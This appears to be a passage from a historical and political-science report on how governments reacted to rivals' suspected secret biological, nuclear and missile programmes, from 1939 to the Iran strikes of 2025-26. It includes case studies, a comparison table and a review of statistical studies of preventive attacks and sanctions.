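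The effect of the treaty is easier to judge from chemical weapons, which states could still legally possess. In 1984 British officials estimated that the Soviet Union had more than 300,000 tons of nerve agents. The Herald's *Thatcher mooted chemical weapons* reports that Thatcher wondered whether her government would be "negligent" not to build an arsenal. Ministers considered it, but according to the Portland Press Herald she decided the time was not right. The United States resumed production of chemical weapons in 1987.

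In the same decade, the United States responded to the Soviet Union's chemical weapons, which were legal, by arming, but responded to its biological weapons, which were banned, by protesting. This suggests that the ban mattered, but does not prove it. Chemical weapons were also more useful on a battlefield, and Western governments were much surer that the Soviet Union had them. Kelly, Hoffman and Leitenberg also describe no debate in Washington about resuming a biological weapons programme, so the option may never have received serious attention.

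Politics best explains why the protest was private. In 1980 the United States took a disputed case to an international conference within weeks. In 1990 it had a senior defector and said nothing in public, so the strength of the evidence cannot explain the difference. The relationship with Moscow had changed. Gorbachev was negotiating deep cuts in nuclear and conventional forces and had accepted the loss of Eastern Europe, while food shortages and independence movements weakened him at home. According to Leitenberg's slides, Western governments said they hoped to settle the matter without public discussion because they did not want to weaken him further. Davis recalls a similar promise not to attack Moscow publicly, and says the policy came from the top of both governments.

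Private pressure spared Gorbachev embarrassment but also let him keep lying without consequences. He allowed the first visits under this pressure, but the public admission came only after a change of leader. It is impossible to say whether publicity in 1990 would have brought an earlier admission or strengthened the hardliners who attempted a coup in August 1991.

### What a few cases can show about cause

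These cases show that suspicion of a hidden biological programme does not always lead to an arms race. Germany did not build its own programme in the 1940s, and the West did not restart its programmes in the 1980s. The cases also show that strong evidence of a violation does not always lead to force, or even to a public accusation. But they can't show how often each response occurs. Historians know about them because an army overran a country, an accident killed civilians or an insider defected. Programmes that escaped notice are missing, and so are most of the false alarms that officials quietly dropped.

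These cases also involve the same few governments, and each case affected the next. The Allied programmes gave Soviet planners something to copy, and the lies told about Sverdlovsk limited what Soviet officials felt able to admit in 1990. Counting the cases as separate tests would exaggerate how much they show.

Britain and the United States armed around 1940 but protested around 1980. Since 1940 they had gained nuclear weapons, a treaty and decades of experience with germ weapons, and any of these could also explain the change. The comparison with chemical weapons helps because it holds the rival and the decade constant, though the weapons themselves still differ.

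Records of what officials said to each other are better evidence, because they can show which reasons influenced decisions at the time. Yazov's memo shows this for one Soviet decision. The Western record is less complete. Britain is still withholding the prime minister's file on Soviet relations for April and May 1990, when Britain and the United States were preparing their protest. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation lists the file for reconsideration in 2027.

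## How states responded to hidden nuclear and missile programmes

Nuclear and missile programmes have left a much fuller record than biological ones. Governments have declassified many of the files, and in several cases inspectors, satellites or an invading army later showed whether a suspicion was right. The record also includes arms races and military attacks, which are missing from the biological cases. The United States and the Soviet Union raced each other partly on guesses, and governments attacked Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2025 without knowing how far either country's programme had progressed.

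### The physicists who tried to stop publishing

Scientists acting without government backing made the first attempt to keep nuclear physics results secret. In January 1939 news reached New York that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more nuclei, they could cause a chain reaction and perhaps make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had worried about chain reactions since 1933, wanted physicists to keep such results from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!", according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976). Both men thought they were being careful, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard by assuming it was real and taking precautions.

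In March German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. Szilard and his friends then proposed a plan to colleagues abroad. Physicists would still send papers to the journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was clearly safe. Manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Senior British physicists and another American team, in Washington, promised their support.

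The plan required French cooperation, which the French refused to give. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had already reported that fission releases neutrons. Joliot believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. He also thought he might need to publish first to get funding for nuclear power research. An erroneous press release had given his group the impression that the main facts were already leaking out in America. On 22 April 1939 the group published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research followed in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

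In this case, openness set off the competition. In the models of racing, openness is information about how far a rival has got, but a published result can also show every government at once that a weapon may be possible.

A year later, American physicists managed to keep sensitive fission research out of their journals. In the spring of 1940 Fermi, against his own wishes, kept back a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. In June two Berkeley physicists published a result that pointed towards plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee held back the sensitive ones without government involvement,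 long before the United States entered the war. Weart thinks publishing the graphite figure might conceivably have changed the war's course. But the censorship left a gap in the journals that a careful reader could notice.

### What Flerov inferred from the missing papers

Soviet nuclear research largely stopped after Germany invaded in June 1941. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist training with the air force, tried and failed to persuade colleagues and officials to restart it. He became more determined when he found no new papers on nuclear physics in American journals, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. He concluded, rightly, that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin. He warned that once the West had a bomb, it would be too late to argue over who had let Soviet research lapse, according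 to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

Flerov's reasoning was good because physicists had been rushing fission results into print before the silence, and they would not all have lost interest in the subject at once. But he could infer from the missing papers only that work was under way, not how large the American project was or whether it would succeed.

The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not share Flerov's alarm. From May 1942 military intelligence asked it whether other countries were really working on a bomb. The Academy replied that it had no information about nuclear physics abroad and thought military use unlikely during the war, according to Zhang (2023), in *Роль разведки в создании первых образцов советского ядерного оружия*, a Russian-language study of espionage in the Soviet bomb project. Nobody knows whether Stalin saw Flerov's letter. Дьяков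 and Гуревич (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*, a history of the Leningrad institute where Flerov had worked, report that the fate of his original letters is unclear. One letter did reach Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science under the State Defence Committee, which ran the Soviet war effort. Kaftanov understood the subject because he had once visited the Berlin laboratory that discovered fission.

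Soviet spies had better information and had obtained it earlier. By October 1941 they had a report from the MAUD Committee, a British scientific panel that judged a bomb feasible. But Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, at first blocked a proposal to act on this evidence because, in Zhang's account, he was afraid of a quarrel with Britain. He also worried that the British had planted the evidence. He drafted a report for Stalin in March 1942 but sent it only on 6 October. The State Defence Committee had already ordered the Academy, on 28 September, to resume research on uranium.

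Beria's report therefore cannot have caused the order, though other intelligence may have done. Kaftanov had told Stalin about a captured German notebook that contained calculations for a bomb. Vyacheslav Molotov, the committee's deputy chairman, apparently knew some of what the spies had found. Zhang credits these two men with getting the order through. He adds that in the autumn Kaftanov received a letter suggesting that the West was developing a bomb. (Zhang calls the writer G. N. Krylov, which looks like a slip for Flerov.)

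*Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, attributes the Kremlin's new interest to the secret reports. The Wilson Center credits both the reports and Stalin's own scientists. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina write in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (2025) that the leaders listened to scientists whom intelligence supported. All three work at the institute that grew out of the Soviet project, and who gets the credit is a sensitive matter in Russia. Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that the quarrel over whether to credit scientists or spies is also about whether the country can advance only by borrowing from the West.

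This evidence suggests that espionage influenced officials more than Flerov's letter did. Espionage gave them details from several stolen or captured documents, while Flerov could offer only an inference that the Academy did not share. His letter probably helped by showing an already worried official that a Soviet physicist agreed with him.

The order asked only for a report by April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, began with 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes and 30,000 roubles, and his laboratory had about 100 staff in 1944. The project stayed small while Soviet leaders had only strong suspicions of a rival programme. Stalin authorised a crash programme only in August 1945, after Hiroshima gave them proof. A shortage of uranium may explain part of the delay. Chernyshev (2025), who works at the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov, argues that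 because of this shortage, an earlier decision to accelerate would hardly have brought the bomb forward.

### Racing against a German bomb and a Soviet hydrogen bomb

American work on the bomb began with the fear that Germany would get one first. "We were very much afraid of the Nazis," recalled Victor Weisskopf, one of Szilard's allies. Refugee scientists acted on this fear at once, but the government was slow to follow. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein prepared a warning for President Roosevelt, who set up a committee on uranium that did very little. When Szilard asked the committee about secrecy in April 1940, it only suggested that physicists might censor themselves.

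Some Germans may have had the same fear about the Americans. Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist in the German project, later wrote that Berlin took nuclear physics seriously once it heard that the American military was paying for atomic research. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, the US government had allocated no money for a bomb before the war broke out. Heisenberg's account needs some caution, because after the war he had reason to present German work as a response to someone else's.

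The Allies also used sabotage. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain wrecked the heavy-water plant that the German project depended on. Kovalchuk and colleagues describe the project as already stalling in 1942 and effectively sidelined by 1943, mainly because of poor priorities and organisation. American investigators who followed the Allied armies concluded in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb. Like the Allied biological programmes, the American project continued anyway. Its leaders had a costly weapon nearly ready and a war with Japan still to win.

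The United States had even less information when it decided to build a hydrogen bomb. When President Truman approved the work in January 1950, its supporters argued that the Soviet Union, which had tested an atomic bomb much earlier than expected, might already be ahead. Holloway notes that the United States had no information about the Soviet programme before the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test in August 1953.

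Soviet scientists were working on a hydrogen bomb, and had first become interested in it through spies' reports about American research. But Klaus Fuchs, their best source at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given them an early American design that could not work. In 1952 the physicist Hans Bethe argued that this information would only lead the Russians to the same failure. Edward Teller disagreed and thought they might be well ahead. Documents that became available in the 1990s support Bethe, since Soviet designers persisted with the faulty idea until early 1954 while developing a different bomb of their own. The documents also show that Truman's decision to develop a hydrogen bomb made the Soviet effort more urgent. The Americans were right that a rival programme existed, but they exaggerated its lead and sped it up by acting on their fear.

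### The missile gap

In July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea, which became known as Open Skies, as espionage. The Americans would have given up less secrecy than the Soviets, because much of their military was already visible to anyone who read newspapers or drove past a base. A year later Eisenhower began sending U-2 spy planes over Soviet territory without permission.

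The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. That December, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have about ten prototype missiles ready by mid-1959 at the latest. They thought it could have 100 missiles one year after the first ones were ready, and 500 within two or three years. The analysts were estimating what Soviet industry might be able to build, because they had seen almost nothing of an actual force.

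The U-2 flights covered only part of the Soviet Union, and they ended after the Soviets shot down a plane in May 1960. Photographs with no missiles in them could mean that the Soviets had few missiles or that the planes had not flown over them. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to believe the planes had missed them, while the Army and Navy tended to believe there were few. In June 1961 the agencies still jointly estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers.

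Satellite photographs settled the argument within months. In September 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, with no marked increase expected in the near future. The true number was probably even lower, and the missile gap was in the United States' favour.

By then the Americans were building quickly. Eisenhower had resisted the larger demands but approved several kinds of missile. John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, sped up the Minuteman land-based missile and Polaris submarine programmes early in 1961 and did not slow them after the September estimate. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen and 41 Polaris submarines. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, admitted in a speech that year that better information about Soviet plans would have made so large an arsenal unnecessary. He said the government had insured itself against what the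 Soviet Union was able to build.

McNamara's statement is unusually direct testimony that uncertainty about a rival caused arms racing, but that uncertainty does not explain the whole build-up. He was arguing against new spending on missile defence, which gave him a reason to blame past excess on poor information. His department also fixed the total of 1,000 Minuteman missiles after the missile gap had disappeared. Pressure from Congress and the Air Force, which had asked for many more, must account for some of the build-up.

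Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missile strength resembles the "deterrence by doubt" in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where uncertainty protects a weaker state. In that model the stronger power can only attack or hold back, but the United States could also build more missiles. When it did, the bluff left the Soviet Union further behind. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official said publicly that the United States was well ahead and that Soviet secrecy had not hidden this. The next year Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up the difference.

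### Iraq's disarmament and the invasion of 2003

Iraq is the clearest case of a war over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. The Iraqi government had earlier possessed such weapons and lied about them, which is a large part of why so few people believed its denials in 2003.

After the Gulf War, in April 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and any nuclear weapons work. Sanctions would stay in place until it complied. Iraq declared some chemical weapons and missiles but denied having a nuclear or biological weapons programme. In June, inspectors filmed lorries taking away uranium enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In September, Iraqi troops surrounded a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not give back documents about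 nuclear weapons work.

That summer the government secretly destroyed much of what it had failed to declare, including biological weapons, and kept few records. It had hoped to get rid of the weapons without admitting to them, but as a result it could no longer show what had happened to them.

The biological programme took inspectors longest to uncover. Iraq described its main production plant, al-Hakam, as an animal feed factory. By 1995 inspectors had found that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than any civilian use required. That July Iraq admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. In August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. The government then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents, and led inspectors to a large store of documents on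 a farm. The inspectors destroyed al-Hakam in 1996.

Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. This was broadly true, but he was a regime insider speaking just after four years of false declarations, and the inspectors had no reliable way to check his claim. As in Moscow in 1990, earlier lies had made it harder for officials to tell the truth and for others to believe them.

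Iraq ordered the American inspectors out in November 1997 and stopped cooperating with the rest during 1998. The UN withdrew them that December, just before the American and British bombing, and Iraq refused to let them return, so the common claim that Iraq expelled the inspectors in 1998 is inaccurate. A few weeks later, American newspapers reported that Washington had used the inspections as cover for its own eavesdropping. Iraq had used its complaints about spies as an excuse for obstruction, but they were partly justified.

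For almost four years nobody inspected Iraq, and its rivals relied on old findings and new informants. In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Their account of mobile biological laboratories depended heavily on one Iraqi refugee in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted making the story up.

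Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 under threat of invasion. They visited hundreds of sites, found no stocks of banned weapons and no revived nuclear programme, and supervised the destruction of missiles that exceeded the permitted range. In early March 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, but the invasion began on 20 March.

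The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons. Its nuclear weapons programme had ended in 1991, and the team found no evidence of plans for a new biological weapons programme after 1996. The team also concluded that Saddam wanted to resume some of this work once sanctions ended.

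### Why Saddam Hussein did not clear himself

David Lake argues that Saddam wanted Iran and his opponents at home to stay unsure whether Iraq had banned weapons. Saddam gave this some support after his capture, when he told an American interrogator that he had worried more about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran than about how the United States would react to his turning inspectors away. But he was a prisoner explaining his own defeat, and a deliberate bluff would make him look shrewder than being unable to prove that Iraq had no such weapons.

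The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied captured Iraqi records, argues that the regime faced a "cheater's dilemma" rather than following a consistent plan to look armed. Each admission could build trust, but it also exposed earlier lies and gave inspectors new questions. Orders from the top also worked badly, because officials who had spent years hiding things were afraid to hand them over and some leaders did not know what their subordinates still had.

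These habits did harm in the final months before the invasion. Late in 2002 Saddam told his senior commanders that Iraq had no such weapons and ordered cooperation. Officials then searched their sites for traces of old programmes so that inspectors would find nothing incriminating. American intelligence overheard some of this and took it for concealment of current weapons, which would have sounded the same. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell played intercepted conversations to the Security Council.

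Saddam also had little to gain from clearing himself. From 1997 American officials indicated that sanctions would last as long as he stayed in power, and in 1998 Congress made his removal official policy. In Debs and Monteiro's model, too, the target has little reason to disclose anything, because disclosure does not improve its terms.

In his Duck of Minerva post, Lake still finds it puzzling that Saddam did not give way when war was almost certain. A reader objected in the comments that Saddam had mostly given in to the inspectors in the last month or two. Blix's reports partly support the reader, since they describe good access to sites and, towards the end, more active cooperation. By then Saddam had no weapons to surrender and few records to prove that he had none. By the end, Washington was also demanding that he leave the country, which no inspection could have satisfied.

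### North Korea and China, where Washington held back

North Korea broke with the inspectors while the United States was preparing to invade Iraq. Under a 1994 agreement, it had frozen its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. In October 2002 American diplomats accused it of secretly developing a second route to a bomb through enriched uranium. The Americans said North Korea had admitted this, but North Korea denied it. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments in November. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

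The evidence against North Korea was far better than the evidence against Iraq, because North Korea was openly restarting a plutonium plant that inspectors knew well. Yet the US government chose talks and sanctions. It had considered bombing the same site in 1994 and expected a war that would kill huge numbers of people in South Korea, whose capital is within range of the North's artillery. That danger remained, and American forces were busy elsewhere. The risks of attacking explain the difference between the two cases better than the strength of the evidence does.

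The suspicion about uranium proved right, although American officials became less sure of it for a time. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant. Acting on the suspicion may still have been a mistake, because the dispute over the hidden uranium programme ended monitoring of the known plutonium programme, which supplied the material for the first bombs. Defenders of the decision reply that a government caught cheating on uranium would not have kept its plutonium programme shut down for long, though the record does not show whether they are right.

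North Korea let inspectors return in 2007 and expelled them again in 2009. In response, Japan bought missile defences and South Korea developed longer-range missiles. Neither built a nuclear weapon, mainly because the United States promised to protect them.

Washington had made a similar choice about China forty years earlier. American spy planes and satellites photographed Chinese nuclear sites in the early 1960s, but analysts could not tell how close China was to a test. President Kennedy was alarmed and had his envoy sound out Khrushchev about joint action in July 1963, but Khrushchev showed no interest. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson found in declassified files that officials also considered air strikes and sabotage. A State Department study advised against force, arguing that bombing would only delay the programme. It also concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the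 balance of power, because using it would invite a devastating reply.

In August 1964 US intelligence analysts thought China was unlikely to test a nuclear bomb before the end of the year, because they did not realise that it was already producing enough enriched uranium. In September President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear facilities, and China tested a bomb on 16 October. Bas and Coe warn that a government which thinks it has time may wait too long. But better intelligence would probably have made little difference in this case, since the main argument against attacking was that the United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb.

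### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

Iran became less open about its nuclear programme in stages. The 2015 nuclear deal gave the IAEA unusually wide access. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, although inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran began to exceed those limits in 2019, ended the extra inspections in 2021 and removed many of the agency's cameras in 2022. Because Iran reduced access after the United States had left the deal, its later secrecy is hard to read as a simple sign of guilt.

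By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Inspectors knew the size of the stock because they still measured it, but they could not establish what Iran meant to do with it. American intelligence chiefs had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon, while Israel said it had evidence of secret work on one. On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to make a bomb.

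The strikes heavily damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but they also left nobody outside Iran able to locate with confidence the uranium stock that inspectors had been measuring. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors in July, then agreed in Cairo in September on a way to resume inspections. Britain, France and Germany then brought back UN sanctions, and Iran declared the agreement dead after the agency's board demanded a full account of the uranium in November. Further strikes followed in the war of 2026, and the dispute over access was still deadlocked that November.

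Debs and Monteiro assume that an attack stops the target from arming for a while. The strikes on Iran may have done so, but they also made any new attempt harder to detect, which in their model can make a later war more likely. A government that had stopped short of building a bomb before the strikes may also be more eager to build one afterwards. No one can measure either effect until inspectors return or a weapon appears.

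### How the cases compare

Sanctions count as pressure in the table if the states imposing them offered to lift them in return for access or disarmament, and as isolation if those states were only cutting contact in response to the rival's secrecy. Isolation seldom appears because most of these rivals had little contact left to cut. Racing was strongest between great powers, while the United States mostly pressed weaker states or tolerated them. That difference comes from a small sample, and in almost every case the United States was the state that suspected its rival.

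| Case | Pressure | Arms racing | Mutual isolation | Was the suspicion right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies and a German bomb, 1939–45 | Sabotage | Strong | Strong, as both sides stopped publishing | Partly: the project existed but stalled |
| Soviet Union and an American bomb, 1942–45 | None | Weak until Hiroshima, then strong | None; it relied on spies | Yes |
| United States and a Soviet hydrogen bomb, 1950–53 | Little | Strong | Little that was new | Partly: the programme existed, but the feared lead did not |
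| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Little beyond the Open Skies offer | Strong | Little | No |
| United States and China, to 1964 | Officials considered force and rejected it | Little | Little that was new | Yes, and the test came sooner than expected |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Sanctions, bombing and invasion | None | Little | Yes in 1991; no in 2003 |
| North Korea, from 2002 | Sanctions and talks | Some, in missiles and missile defence | Little | Yes |
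| Iran, 2025–26 | Sanctions and bombing | None visible | Little | Unresolved |

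## Statistical studies of many weapons programmes

The nuclear programmes of Iraq, Iran and North Korea are well known because they led to crises or wars. Researchers who count every known programme also include those of Australia, Egypt, Argentina, Brazil and other countries whose efforts ended quietly. In these larger samples, attacks are rare, even on programmes that seemed close to producing a bomb.

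### When states attack nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, used data from 1941 to 2000 to study when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the two factors that mattered most were a history of violent conflict between the two states and an authoritarian government in the target. Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, for example, but left Algeria's nuclear plants alone. Algeria was unfriendly too, but had never fought a major war with Israel.

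The estimated coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If the model is a logit, the usual kind for yes-or-no outcomes, a history of conflict multiplies the odds by about 17, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 120. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, reports that Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 from the original data and code. This rules out a calculation error, but it doesn't test how Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases.

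The classification matters because most of the strikes happened during wars. Allied forces attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Iraq's raids on the Iranian power plant at Bushehr were part of a wider campaign against economic targets. States at war bomb each other's industry anyway, so these strikes are weak evidence of how a government responds to a suspected programme in peacetime. The study's weakest assumption is probably that wartime and peacetime attacks have the same causes.

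In a 2009 working paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps also reported evidence against the idea that fear of retaliation or condemnation deters attackers. Some individual decisions fit poorly with this finding. India planned to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but held back, partly because officials expected other countries to condemn it. In 2007 President Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb a Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback", and Israel bombed it instead. With so few attacks to study, failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none, and an average across many pairs of states can hide an effect that decided a few cases.

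### Whether a nearly finished bomb invites attack

In Bas and Coe's model, a rival waits until a weapon seems imminent and then attacks. To test this, they combined records of attacks with American intelligence estimates of when each country would get the bomb. They counted a programme as "nearing success" if the earliest date in the most likely range was four years away or less.

Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarises the results for 219 cases. Each case is presumably one year of one programme, since there are far more cases than programmes. Governments attacked in about 6% of cases when the bomb seemed near and 1.9% when it seemed further off. They were also more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when it seemed near.

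Even when a programme seemed close to success, its rivals usually did not attack it in a given year. But at a risk of 6% a year, a programme that spends four years in this position has about a 22% chance of being attacked.

These percentages are based on a handful of attacks. If the 219 cases split evenly between near and far, the rates would represent about seven attacks and two. Moving one attack from the first group to the second would reduce the first rate from about three times the second to about twice. The online appendix to *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* shows that Bas and Coe had to make many decisions about how to classify cases. They added the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the 2007 strike on Syria, but left out the American strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 because they saw them as punishment. They also assumed that Washington seriously considered attacking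 Libya in 2003, although the files that could confirm this are still secret. Dropping that assumption and similar ones about Iran does not change the overall result.

Most of the estimates are American, which is a harder problem because the potential attacker was often Israel or another state. Bas and Coe assume that allies shared much of their intelligence. They had no compiled estimates for Iraq in 1981 or Syria in 2007, and they assume that no potential attacker thought either country was close to a bomb, since neither had finished a suitable reactor. Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria in those years, its two best known, therefore count against the prediction.

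Fuhrmann suggests a different explanation for the raids on Iraq and Syria. Each country depended on one main facility, so a single raid could set back the whole programme. A government that sees such a target may strike early, before the programme spreads to more sites. The strikes on Iran since 2025 better fit the prediction of a late attack. Rosa & Roubini's *The Iran War and the Future of Proliferation* (2026) argues that Iran's fatal error was to stay close to a bomb without building one.

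Beardsley and Asal (2013), in *Nuclear-Weapons Programs and the Security Dilemma*, connect nuclear weapons programmes to Jervis's security dilemma. A study by Sobek, Foster and Robison (abstract carried by the Rising Powers Initiative) estimates how seeking nuclear weapons affects a state's risk of armed conflict of any kind, including raids on nuclear plants. The closer a state came to acquiring the weapons, the more likely others were to attack it, especially over territory. Once it had them, the risk fell sharply, but not below the risk for states that had never tried. On these figures, a state faces years of added danger and ends up about as safe as it was before the programme. This assumes that the programme caused the danger, but states also start programmes because they already expect a war, which would produce the same pattern.

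### How accurate intelligence estimates have been

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount compiled the American estimates that Bas and Coe used for most programmes. An early version of their work, *Misunderestimation* (2006), found that American analysts overestimated the progress of some programmes and underestimated that of others. A rival's beliefs about a programme may therefore predict whether it attacks, even if they are wrong.

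Later archival work does not settle whether intelligence agencies more often overestimate or underestimate other states' weapons programmes. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. In these two cases, the agencies did not habitually exaggerate unless they expected an arms race, whereas earlier studies of American intelligence had found a tendency to overestimate. Good Authority, a political science site, describes a wider comparison that includes East German intelligence. In that comparison, American agencies underestimated more often than they overestimated.

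Whether a forecast counts as correct depends partly on how researchers score it. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India tested a device in May 1974, five years and four months after the forecast. The forecast was technically correct, but a minister who relied on it would have been badly misled. Later in 1969 the committee promised six months' warning of an atmospheric test and longer for a full-scale underground one. No such warning came before the 1974 test, although the committee had acknowledged that India might prepare a demonstration at short notice.

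*Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* also finds that more information about a government's intentions did not alone make assessments more accurate. This fits poorly with models in which better monitoring steadily reduces mistakes. But a country's attitude to non-proliferation agreements gave analysts useful clues. The sample is only two countries, and both had programmes whose purpose was unusually ambiguous.

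### Sanctions and programmes that never started

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions look much less effective than they are because a list of programmes leaves out the governments that sanctions deterred from starting one. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of American sanctions credible, and the United States began to impose them regularly. Miller finds that sanctions have since failed to stop programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them.

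Nicholas Miller of Brown University gives rough numbers for this argument. Nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, about one every two years, but only a couple have done so since, about one every fifteen years. States that depended more on the United States were also more likely to abstain, as the theory predicts.

The argument's main weakness is that states that depended on the United States often had its protection too. South Korea had reason to fear losing American trade and aid, but the United States had also promised to defend it, and either could explain why it gave up its programme. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and gained members over the same decades, is another possible explanation for states' restraint. Other specialists have still found Miller's evidence persuasive. In a roundtable on his later book published by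 ISSF, an international security forum, Andrew Coe agreed that the book "convincingly establishes" that American sanctions have been effective.

The threat of sanctions also works only if a government expects relief when it complies. The American think tank CNAS (2019) warned that the United States had punished Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya even after they took steps to limit their programmes. Future governments may conclude that they will face sanctions whatever they do.

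Pressure can also end in a bargain, which a count of attacks would miss. In a later study, Bas and Coe argue that states are most likely to agree to stop a programme when it is rudimentary or thought to be nearly finished. A late deal has to be more generous, because the state is giving up more. If a government expects to be offered one, it will refuse an early deal and keep working. The threat of sanctions is enough to enforce an early deal, but a late one needs the threat of immediate conflict.

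### How one state's cheating affects others

Kaplow (2022), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions*, comes closest to measuring how suspicion affects arming. He argues that members of a treaty comply only as long as they expect others to, and that they judge this partly from the treaty's track record. Using data on nuclear weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010, he finds that members were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when more violations had occurred recently.

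The study assumes that violations changed what governments believed about each other. But a worsening regional rivalry could lead several states to cheat at around the same time, even if none was reacting to another's breach. It is also unclear whether governments were racing a particular rival. A violation on another continent might lead them to arm because it made the treaty look weak, even if no neighbour had become more threatening.

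Contact can also help a weapons programme. Brown and Kaplow studied the technical help the IAEA has given its members since 1972. They found that states that received help related to making or processing nuclear fuel were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. This gives governments some reason to restrict exchange with a suspected rival, although states that already wanted a bomb may have been keener to ask for such help.

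In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow built statistical models on data from one period and tested how well they predicted programmes in others. He found that the causes of proliferation had shifted over time. Studies that pool data from several decades may therefore be a poor guide to what a state will do now.

### What the data leave out

Statistical studies cannot include programmes that nobody has discovered, and this can distort their results. Suppose there have been 40 programmes, 20 loosely guarded and 20 well hidden, and that rivals attacked three of the loosely guarded ones and one of the hidden ones. Hiding a programme then cut the risk of attack from 15% to 5%. Suppose also that historians later learn of 18 loosely guarded programmes and only eight hidden ones, and that these 26 include all four that were attacked. In their data, the risk is 17% for loosely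 guarded programmes and 12.5% for hidden ones, so secrecy seems to offer little protection. The overall risk also looks too high, at 15% instead of 10%.

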